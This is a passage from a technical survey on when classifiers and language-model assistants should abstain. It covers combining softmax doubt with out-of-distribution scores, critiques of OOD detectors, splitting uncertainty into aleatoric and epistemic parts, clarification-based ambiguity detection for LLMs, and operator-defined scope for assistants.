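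Although *s* is a single number with one threshold, the designer cannot compute it from doubt among the known classes alone.

The same is true of the chance that an answer is correct. Suppose half of all inputs come from the unfamiliar source. An input with *g* = 3 then has a 1 in 4 chance of being familiar, so the chance that the "clear but unfamiliar" input is labeled correctly is only 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. An ideal confidence score would be 0.24, while a softmax score that perfectly matched the familiar data would be 0.95.

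The rule also differs from a pair of separate thresholds. A system that accepts inputs with *r* up to 0.4 and *g* up to 0.5 would accept an input with *r* = 0.39 and *g* = 0.49, whose combined score at α = 0.5 is 0.83. It would reject one with *r* = 0.41 and *g* = 0, whose score is 0.41. Separate thresholds are easier to explain to a user, but they don't account for how two moderate risks add up.

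In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived a similar rule from a limit on the share of all inputs that the system may reject. Their rule becomes Chow's rule when letting an unfamiliar input through carries no penalty, and a threshold on the likelihood ratio when only unfamiliar inputs matter.

They also show that a softmax threshold can fail badly when unfamiliar inputs belong to a class missing from the training data. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of belonging to the missing class, a 9% chance of being a car, and a 0.5% chance each of being a van or a truck. A classifier trained only on the three vehicle classes rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which raises "car" to 0.90. For a difficult photograph of a familiar vehicle, the same classifier might give 0.60 to "car" and 0.20 to each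 of the others. A threshold of 0.80 would then reject this photograph, which certainly shows a vehicle, while accepting the first input, which probably isn't one.

Narasimhan and colleagues describe the best rule in this setting as the exact opposite of the usual one, because it rejects an input when the top probability is above a threshold. Their threshold changes from input to input and already includes the probability of the missing class. High confidence isn't itself a sign of novelty, and a fixed threshold lacks the information needed to detect novelty.

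Not everyone accepts the division. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats abstention as separating the inputs a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and does not distinguish between kinds of shift in the data. This fits Jaeger and colleagues' proposed aim of catching every failure with one test. But if the wrong answers include answers to unfamiliar inputs, the designer still needs to know what those inputs look like.

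### Why familiar data are not enough

The designer can estimate *r* from familiar examples with known labels. The likelihood ratio *g* is harder to estimate, because its numerator describes inputs the designer has not collected. Franc and colleagues prove that an algorithm given only familiar data, with at least two different selectors to choose from, cannot guarantee a nearly optimal result for every possible source of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much of that data it has.

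Suppose, for example, that half of the familiar photographs show vehicles by day and half show them by night, the classifier does equally well on both, and the system has to accept at least half of the familiar inputs. If all unfamiliar photographs look like the daytime ones, the system should accept only the night-time ones. If they all look like the night-time ones, it should do the opposite. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm given only those data must treat both cases the same way, and it will do badly in at least one.

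The result concerns guarantees that hold without any assumptions about the data. A detector built from familiar data can still work well if its designer correctly guesses how unfamiliar inputs will differ. That guess is an extra assumption, and additional familiar data cannot confirm it.

Franc and colleagues propose collecting the missing information after deployment. Their method, POSCOD, uses labelled familiar data and an unlabelled collection of the inputs the system receives, both familiar and unfamiliar. A second classifier learns to separate the unlabelled collection from the familiar data. An input that is much more common in the collection than in the familiar data probably comes from the unfamiliar source. The method also estimates how much of the collection is unfamiliar, and uses that estimate to convert the second classifier's output into *g*. The unfamiliar inputs don't need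 labels, but no portion of them can look exactly like the familiar data.

### SIRC and plug-in rules

The standard practical method before these theorems was SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), which Xia and Bouganis (2022) introduced in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They had noticed that methods that were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs were often worse at finding mistakes. On a network trained with 200 ImageNet classes, using the energy score instead of softmax raised the average AUROC for separating correct answers from unfamiliar images (0.910 to 0.921) but lowered the AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers on familiar images (0.904 to 0.821). A detector can look better at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs simply because it gives wrong answers on familiar images scores closer to those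 of right answers, which doesn't help a system that should reject both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs.

SIRC keeps the softmax score as its main signal and brings in a second score only when that score is unusually low. Leaving out the minus sign that turns it into a confidence score, the formula is

(*S*₁max − *S*₁) × (1 + exp(−*b*(*S*₂ − *a*))).

*S*₁ is the softmax score, with a maximum of 1, and *S*₂ is a measure taken from the network's internal features, such as their overall size. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the average of *S*₂ on familiar data, and *b* to 1 divided by that standard deviation. For an input with a softmax score of 0.95, the first factor is 0.05. If its *S*₂ is average, the second factor is about 1.05 and the result stays at about 0.05. If its *S*₂ is five standard deviations below average, the second factor is about 8.4 and the result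 rises to 0.42.

SIRC kept nearly all of softmax's ability to find mistakes, with the AUROC for that task falling by less than 0.002. For unfamiliar images, the AUROC ranged from 0.915 to 0.934 across four versions of SIRC, compared with 0.910 and 0.918 for the two softmax-based scores used on their own.

Multiplying has the drawback that a softmax score of exactly 1 makes the first factor, and so the result, zero however unfamiliar the input is. The rule from the theorem adds the two quantities instead, so a large *g* is enough for rejection. Franc and colleagues tested a plug-in version of this rule, which uses estimates of *r* and *g* in place of the true values, against SIRC on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives their penalty in per cent, with α = 0.5, averaged over all levels of acceptance of familiar inputs. Lower penalties are better. SSB-Hard contains classes similar to ImageNet's,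 NINCO is a hand-checked set of images from new classes, and Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns. "Existing" means the best of three second scores that need no unfamiliar data, and "learned" means *g* as POSCOD estimates it.

| Selector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 12.15 |
| Learned *g* alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 13.19 |
| SIRC with existing score | 16.99 | 12.96 | 9.54 |
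| Additive rule with existing score | 17.40 | 13.37 | 6.95 |
| SIRC with learned *g* | 14.27 | 12.67 | 10.50 |
| Additive rule with learned *g* | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.38 |

With existing scores, SIRC is slightly ahead on two of the three data sets. The large improvement appears only when the additive rule uses a *g* learned partly from unfamiliar images. Neither softmax nor *g* does nearly as well alone, which is good evidence that they carry different information.

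Two qualifications apply. POSCOD learned from unfamiliar images taken from the same data set as those in the test, so the designer effectively knew what kind of novelty to expect. SIRC's usual settings were also a poor match for the learned *g*. In a related comparison, Franc and colleagues estimated *g* from purely unfamiliar images and tuned both methods on the test images, which is impossible in practice. SIRC then scored 6.59 on SSB-Hard and 6.61 on NINCO, close to the additive rule's 5.88 and 6.67. The quality of the second measurement therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula.

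Experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues support the same conclusion. They applied an additive rule to an ImageNet network without any unfamiliar training data and tested it on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The version that gave the best result on five of the eight sets used a "residual" score, which measures the part of the network's features that lies outside the range typical of familiar images. On photographs of celebrities, for instance, the area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for the better SIRC version and 0.241 for softmax. But it did worse than softmax (0.378 against 0.325) on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers. A version based on the size of the features did worse than softmax on all eight sets.

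SIRC was less vulnerable to a bad second score. With the same measure of feature size, its results stayed within 0.012 of softmax. Xia and Bouganis had found the same resilience on images from colonoscopy videos, where the residual score was worse than chance. A method that adds the residual to the energy score wrongly accepted about 30 percentage points more of these images than the energy score alone, while SIRC lost less than one point. A designer who has samples from deployment can probably do better with the additive rule, but one without them should prefer a combination that falls back on softmax.

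Training on samples of unfamiliar inputs doesn't always help either. When Narasimhan and colleagues tested on a different kind of unfamiliar image from the one used in training, versions trained only on familiar data often did better. For a classifier of small photographs tested on house numbers, the version trained with unrelated random images scored 0.289, worse than the 0.223 for the version based on feature size, which was trained without them.

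### Whether existing scores measure unfamiliarity

The case for measuring doubt and unfamiliarity separately assumes that some available score measures unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) deny this in *Position*, and at greater length in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They examine detectors built from classifiers trained only on familiar classes. They argue that softmax and similar scores indicate uncertainty about which known label applies, that feature distances indicate whether the classifier's internal representation of the input is unusual, and that neither gives the probability that the input came from another source.

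In the simplest experiment, researchers trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs to tell a cat from a truck, and its internal features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring unfamiliarity separately does not help here, because the network has already discarded the information that the measurement would need.

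To find out how much information larger networks discard, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple "oracle" classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors have no such access to the unfamiliar ones. They took the oracle's remaining error as a limit for every detector based on those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that are hard to distinguish from ImageNet's, this error was still above 5% for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. (A more complex oracle might find differences that a simple one misses, so the limit is not strict.)

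Existing detectors stayed well below the oracle, mainly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose these directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. This is a concrete example of the theorem that familiar data alone cannot determine *g*.

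Softmax and other uncertainty scores misjudged both familiar and unfamiliar images. Networks were unsure about the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one defensible label. The scores separated these familiar photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as certain about pictures of striped patterns as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models, score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

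An experiment on text is less convincing. A language model trained on the MultiNLI data set to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of the examples from another data set, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may well answer its examples correctly even though they come from a different source, just as the classifier in Jaeger and colleagues' example recognises an unfamiliar ape.

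Li, Lu and colleagues go through several proposed remedies and find limits in each:

- Adding a softmax score to a feature distance helped on some combinations of model and data but not consistently, since both can fail on the same inputs.
- Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most of the new classes they tested, but reduced accuracy by over ten percentage points on altered images of known classes.
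- Adding an "unseen" class worked only for inputs close to the examples used to train it. A network learned "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice.

They make a similar complaint about measures of epistemic uncertainty, which become less useful for detection as the amount of familiar data grows.

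Distance rejection uses a model of how common each input is among familiar data, which supplies only half of the likelihood ratio. In an example from the paper, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −2 is rarer among familiar data than a value of 1, so a density test treats it as more suspicious. But both sources produce a value of 1 equally often, so *g* = 1 there, while at −2 it is about 0.0025. The density test therefore ranks the two values in the wrong order. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled basis for detection, rather than a patch for tests that use density alone.

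So the criticism supports the idea that doubt and unfamiliarity are different, but rejects many of the tools meant to measure the difference. Those tools can still be useful. Several of them separate correct answers from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of around 0.9, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. But they rule out relying on such a score for kinds of novelty that nobody has tested.

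Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to this argument and presents his findings as complementary to it. He traced one failure to a badly built test. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, at recognising memos as unfamiliar. But memos were among the model's training classes and were also in the data that defined "familiar" for the detector, so treating them as familiar was correct. After he removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

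This kind of mistake does not account for the failures that Li, Lu and colleagues report. Balachandran developed a check for it and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. The check flagged only one pair, where he had expected a false alarm because the classes are so similar. In 19 settings without the mistake, he found the same gap between what a model's responses contain and what detectors can use. A simple classifier given labelled examples of both groups separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. A model often contains information about unfamiliarity, but a designer may need examples of the unfamiliar inputs to find it.

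## The view that splitting uncertainty into two kinds gives the second signal

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs work best when the designer has examples of such inputs, but designers often have none. Splitting a model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts seems to avoid this problem. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more training data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could reduce. The hope is that the first marks hard or ambiguous inputs and the second marks inputs unlike the training data, so that a system could get both signals from its own predictions.

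The two kinds would also call for different responses, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026). If an image classifier is unsure about a clearly visible but unfamiliar object, a human may recognise it. If something is blocking the object from view, a human can't identify it either, and the remedy is to take a new picture.

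### Average entropy and disagreement

The usual method trains several models for the same task and compares their predictions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the labels. With two labels, entropy is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement between the members.

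The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which researchers usually compute by subtracting the average entropy from the total.

Suppose two models distinguish cars from vans. The table shows three possible pairs of predictions.

| Probability of "car" from each model | Total (bits) | Average entropy: aleatoric | Disagreement: epistemic |
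|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both of the top two rows, so a single confidence score cannot distinguish them, but splitting the uncertainty into two kinds can. When both models give 50/50, they agree that the picture could show either vehicle, perhaps because it is blurred. When each gives a different label with certainty, the training data have not settled which of two rules is right, but more data might.

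Suppose the bottom row describes a photograph of a dog. Both parts are close to zero, as they would be for a clear photograph of a car. Models that learned from the same data may well extrapolate in the same way, so their disagreement may not reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Larger networks may make this worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier work on "epistemic collapse", in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks grow.

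The formula also prevents both parts from being high at once. With two labels the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so if every model gives 50/50, the disagreement must be zero. A picture that is both blurred and unfamiliar may therefore be scored as only blurred.

### How strongly the two estimates correlate

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the split works on real images. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods allow the entropy split because they produce a range of plausible predictions for each image, as an ensemble does.

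On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means that both estimates rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A second decomposition formula gave similar results. An image with a high value for one estimate therefore nearly always had a high value for the other.

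Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty could separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from artificially corrupted ones. They compared estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with how much people disagreed when labelling the same picture. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement.

The Mahalanobis distance from the training classes was the exception. It was the best method for detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, the correlation between the two was only 0.15. But this pair measures doubt and unfamiliarity separately from the start, so its success does not show that one uncertainty can be split into two useful signals. The researchers had also trained the distance detector on corruptions of the same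 strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they used stronger ones.

The corruption test is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. A blurred photograph is unlike the training photographs, but blurring also removes information, so a good aleatoric estimate should rise too. The near-perfect correlations on uncorrupted images are better evidence that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

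### Why correlation need not mean failure

De Jong and colleagues dispute even that evidence. They argue that if ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, so accurate estimates of them must be too. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and accepted that ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45 with their second formula.

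De Jong and colleagues propose two other requirements. Each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and stay the same when only the other kind changes (orthogonality). Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, because an estimate of total uncertainty rises with both kinds and would pass as an estimate of either one.

They test these requirements by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they train the same type of model on 1% to 100% of the data. Less data should raise the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. In the other, they randomly swap the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. Since nobody can observe the true uncertainties, they use the resulting loss of accuracy as a substitute. Their summary measure, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, averages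 the gaps between the four observed correlations and their ideal values of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlations were as follows, with the sign ignored for the unwanted ones:

| Estimate | Correlation with its own kind of uncertainty | Correlation with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Aleatoric | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The epistemic estimate passes both tests, but the aleatoric estimate fails the orthogonality test. For a system that needs a signal of missing knowledge, this result is much better than the high correlations suggested. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also accepts orthogonality as the right test.

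The good result may not carry over to models that start from pretrained weights. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimate should not depend on label noise, but its correlation with label noise was 0.985, compared with 0.312 for an ensemble trained from scratch. De Jong and colleagues point out that Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark used pretrained networks for ImageNet. Pretraining cannot fully explain the high correlations in that benchmark, however, because its CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and their estimates were correlated even more strongly.

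The experiments also measure averages over whole data sets. An estimate can rise correctly on average when the training set shrinks and still be wrong about which images the model has not learned to handle. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It matters for refusal because a system has to decide about one request at a time.

### Tests against known uncertainty

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, tested the uncertainty estimates of 17 methods on individual inputs. They took the inputs of 13 real data tables and generated new numerical outputs from random functions with known amounts of noise. They could therefore calculate both kinds of uncertainty for every input and compare them with the methods' estimates.

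The true aleatoric uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42 with the spread of the functions that still fitted the data, the quantity most methods try to estimate. Accurate estimates of the two would therefore also be somewhat correlated. The estimates from a standard ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly lower than that of the true values. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that by this standard the two estimates are less entangled than the 2024 benchmark suggested, although one method still gave perfectly correlated estimates.

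Estimates that are not entangled can still be inaccurate. The rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across the methods, and with true aleatoric uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.86. One reason is that disagreement measures only part of the epistemic risk. Under squared error, Wizgall and colleagues divide that risk into

- the variance of the functions that remain plausible given the data;
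- the squared distance between the deployed model's prediction and the average of those functions.

Suppose two functions remain equally plausible and give 4 and 6 for some input. Their average is 5 and their variance is 1. If the deployed model predicts 9, its squared distance from the average is 16, and adding the variance gives a full epistemic risk of 17. An ensemble whose members all predict about 9 would show almost no disagreement despite that risk. The two models that were both 99% sure the dog was a car failed in the same way.

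Even a good epistemic estimate may not detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their epistemic estimates could pick out red ones. One of the two most accurate methods, a Gaussian process called VLGP, had an AUROC of 0.979. But red wines lie far from white ones in the data, so a plain distance measure did just as well. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, VLGP's AUROC fell to 0.534, barely above chance, and the neural ensemble did best with 0.666. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both wines reached 0.954, so the measurements were enough to tell most of them apart. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier's uncertainty does not measure whether an input came from another source.

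Better training can at least make the two estimates more distinct. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with separate parameters for the two estimates, one set trained on the model's reducible errors and the other on persistent disagreement about labels. This substantially lowered the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without making predictions worse. But the method needs a training signal for ambiguity, and the epistemic estimate is learned from errors on the available data, which may be a poor guide to new kinds of input.

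### Semantic entropy and clarifications

Training several large language models just to compare them is usually too expensive. Sampling several answers from one model is cheaper, but answers with different wording can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, solves this by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a customer asks the car dealer's assistant for a tyre pressure. Of ten sampled answers, five mean 35 psi and five mean 38 psi, so the semantic entropy is 1 bit. The model may not have learned the right value, or the customer may have left out the model year. Searching the manual would help in the first case and asking the customer for the year would help in the second, but the entropy is the same in both.

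Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate these cases by varying the question instead of the model. A language model first writes several clarified versions of the question. The system then samples answers to each version, and the entropy formula applies with its two parts swapped:

total entropy = disagreement between clarifications (aleatoric) + average entropy after clarification (epistemic).

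If the model always answers 35 psi for last year's car and 38 psi for this year's, the disagreement is 1 bit and the remaining entropy is 0, so the question was ambiguous. If the answers still split evenly after the car's year is added to the question, the disagreement is 0 and the remaining entropy is 1 bit, which points to missing knowledge.

Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, a set of questions in which people have marked the ambiguous ones. Semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.549, close to chance. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty from a simulated ensemble, made by giving the model different worked examples, scored 0.536. The clarification method scored 0.717, and 0.898 with clarifications written by people. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, it scored 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy. The improvement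 with human clarifications suggests that the main difficulty is finding the possible meanings.

This success applies only to the aleatoric part. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic part differs from the traditional definition, since it is the uncertainty that remains after clarification. If a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question, both parts are zero.

### Later results with language models

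Newer models have not made ambiguity easy to detect. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) retested the clarification method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. With Sonnet, the method's AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.720, almost the same as in the original study. On AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous requests for database queries, it scored between 0.565 and 0.583 across the three models.

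Nahum and colleagues argue that the method goes wrong when it compares answers. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same guess for two different meanings, which hides a real ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which creates a false one. To test for these errors, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, replacing a larger model with a smaller one lowered the AUROC by up to 0.042, although the questions were just as ambiguous.

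Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, without generating any answers. Across three data sets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.609 to 0.633 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The improvement in detection is modest, and the method no longer estimates missing knowledge.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, take the opposite view of the model's knowledge. Their example question is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model can ask which film the user means only if it has learned about both. Tang and colleagues therefore want to measure how many of the valid answers a particular model can produce. Their method collects candidate answers, has the model write a clarified question for each, and keeps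 a candidate only if the model reliably gives that answer to its clarified question. This recovered the set of valid answers better than the alternatives did in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set.

The two teams measure different things. Counting the answers a model can give shows which choices it can offer the user. This does not protect a user who meant the 1967 film and gets a confident "Scarlett Johansson" from a model that has learned only about the remake. To protect that user, the system needs to recognise that the question is ambiguous even when it cannot give the other answer.

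Several different answers do not always indicate a problem, either. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has a single correct answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third leaves out information the model would need. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" is of the second kind. A model that names each faction half the time has a semantic entropy of 1 bit but is always right.

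Goloburda and colleagues tested how well 16 uncertainty scores ranked bad responses from five models for rejection, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several correct answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and underspecified questions. All 16 scores fell in the same way. The model's own stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262, on questions with several correct answers.

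Information about ambiguity can improve a confidence score even if a system only needs to predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal helped with every model, data set and uncertainty measure in its experiments. The method needs training examples labeled for ambiguity, which many applications lack.

Attempts to measure missing knowledge by disagreement between models have been less successful. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five copies each of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B and measured how much the copies disagreed on trivia questions. This disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama and 0.498 for Gemma, about the level of chance. The variation between one model's answers to five paraphrases of a question predicted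 wrong answers much better, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.761.

Gemma consistently answered *The Gangster* when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, which was *The Kentuckian*. Copies of a model that share nearly all their weights are likely to share such errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of knowledge.

Taparia and colleagues call the variation between paraphrases "input ambiguity", but this label is doubtful because their paraphrases all preserve the meaning of the question. If the answer changes with the wording, the model's knowledge may be shaky even though the question is clear, and asking the user to clarify it would not help.

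### Whether the split suits a conversation

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) reject the two-way split for language-model agents in their position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. They argue that researchers disagree on what the two kinds are and that the boundary between the kinds disappears in a conversation.

In one of their examples, a learner has narrowed the possible explanations of its data down to two, one that gives a label a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. This resembles the case of the two models that are each certain of a different label. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of explanations that are still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, it could be high or low,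 because the example doesn't specify that distance.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data they collect. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the chosen type of model count this error as irreducible, while others do not, because a curved model would remove it.

In a conversation, whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what the assistant can do next. The customer's question about tyre pressure is ambiguous in a way that no amount of training would fix, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. But the assistant can ask for the model year, which makes the uncertainty reducible unless the customer doesn't know the year. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two engineers who argued in 2009 that modellers use the labels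 simply to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

They propose three subjects for research instead: uncertainty from missing details or an unclear task, follow-up questions that reduce it, and answers that explain in words which possibilities remain and why. They concede that the old terms remain useful for training, especially for choosing which new examples to collect, and that numerical scores are still better than explanations when another program has to apply a threshold.

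Later work has answered the criticism in different ways. Taparia and colleagues accept it and use three sources of uncertainty: the input, the model's knowledge, and the randomness of sampling. Goloburda and colleagues also use three, but replace sampling with the existence of several correct answers. They chose sources that call for different actions, such as searching for missing knowledge or asking the user for missing details. Nahum and colleagues keep the traditional terms but restrict aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity in the input, which gives the term a testable meaning. Wizgall and colleagues fix the model, the data it has seen, and the measure of error before defining either kind of uncertainty.

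These replies make the split workable by stating what could reduce the uncertainty: more training, a search, or an answer from the user. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that assign two permanent numbers to a question, and weaker against an assistant that estimates at each turn whether the user or a manual could supply the missing information.

### Doubt about an answer and doubt about permission

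Splitting uncertainty into two kinds explains why an answer is doubtful, but it cannot show whether a request is outside the scope that someone else has set. If two models had written the same working Python script for the customer on the Chevrolet dealer's website, their average entropy and their disagreement would both have been low, even though the dealer did not want the script. High epistemic uncertainty doesn't put a request out of scope either, since a question about a new car's unfamiliar fault codes is still about cars.

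The same mathematics can describe doubt about the boundary if the input includes the operator's instructions and the model has to judge whether a request is permitted. Suppose the dealer's instructions are to help with buying a car, and a customer asks for a loan-repayment spreadsheet. The instructions could be clarified to include financing or to exclude it. If both clarifications are equally plausible, and the model is certain that the request is permitted under the first and not permitted under the second, the disagreement is 1 bit. Only the dealer can resolve this ambiguity. Without any instructions in the input, each clarification would be a guess about what the dealer wants.

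## The view that an agent's remit is a rule and not a statistic

A car dealer can stop its assistant from discussing loans by adding one sentence to the system prompt, such as "Do not answer questions about financing." A customer's question about monthly repayments is then out of scope, although the question, the model and the correct answer are the same as before. People who see the remit as a rule conclude that no measure of doubt about the answer can show where the remit ends, since the operator can change the remit without changing that doubt.

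### The argument from movable boundaries

An assistant's remit determines which questions it may answer, but not how likely its answers are to be correct, which depends on the question and what the model knows. Suppose one remit covers repairs but not financing, and another covers financing but not repairs. A tester puts the same 100 questions, half on each subject, to the assistant under both remits. Each question is then in scope once and out of scope once, with the same confidence score both times. Because the in-scope and out-of-scope groups contain identical scores, the AUROC for telling them apart by confidence is exactly 0.5, however well the score predicts wrong answers.

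Confidence scores can appear to identify out-of-scope questions as long as the remit stays fixed. Suppose an assistant knows more about repairs than about financing. If the operator allows only questions about repairs, the assistant's confidence might separate in-scope from out-of-scope questions with an AUROC of 0.8. If the operator allows only questions about financing instead, the same scores would give an AUROC of 0.2, because the in-scope and out-of-scope labels are swapped. The first result would be good only because the operator happened to allow the subject the model knew best.

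This argument is about the model's confidence in its answer, not in whatever it says next. A model that has just read an instruction not to discuss financing may give "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 as its first word. That probability depends on the remit, but it isn't an estimate of whether a repayment figure would be correct. To measure confidence in the figure, a tester needs a draft of the answer. Only an experiment can show whether the instruction also affects the model's confidence in that draft.

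Operators may also limit an agent's remit for reasons unrelated to errors. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that is meant to answer only questions about configuration and documentation. If it recommended a treatment, it could breach regulations or professional norms even if the advice were technically correct.

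### Doubt about scope

The best reply is that applying a rule takes judgement, and judgements can be more or less certain. For example, an instruction to help with buying a car neither clearly allows nor clearly excludes the loan-repayment spreadsheet. A designer can set a threshold for the probability that a request is permitted, measure its AUROC and test its calibration, as with confidence.

The reply is right about recognition, but it supports having two signals, because the chance that the operator would not allow a request is different from the chance that the draft answer is wrong. A search may remove doubt about the answer, which depends on the facts, but not doubt about scope, which depends on the operator.

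Confidence and scope recognition also need different tests. A tester has to check the agent's estimates of scope against the operator's decisions, whether or not the agent's drafts are correct.

A model may fail to refuse because it is unsure whether a request is in scope. The operator's wording may leave the case open, or the user's phrasing may obscure what the request is about. But the model may also detect that the request is off-topic and answer anyway because its training rewarded helpfulness. A benchmark that records only whether the model refused cannot distinguish between these explanations.

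### Lists of supported intents

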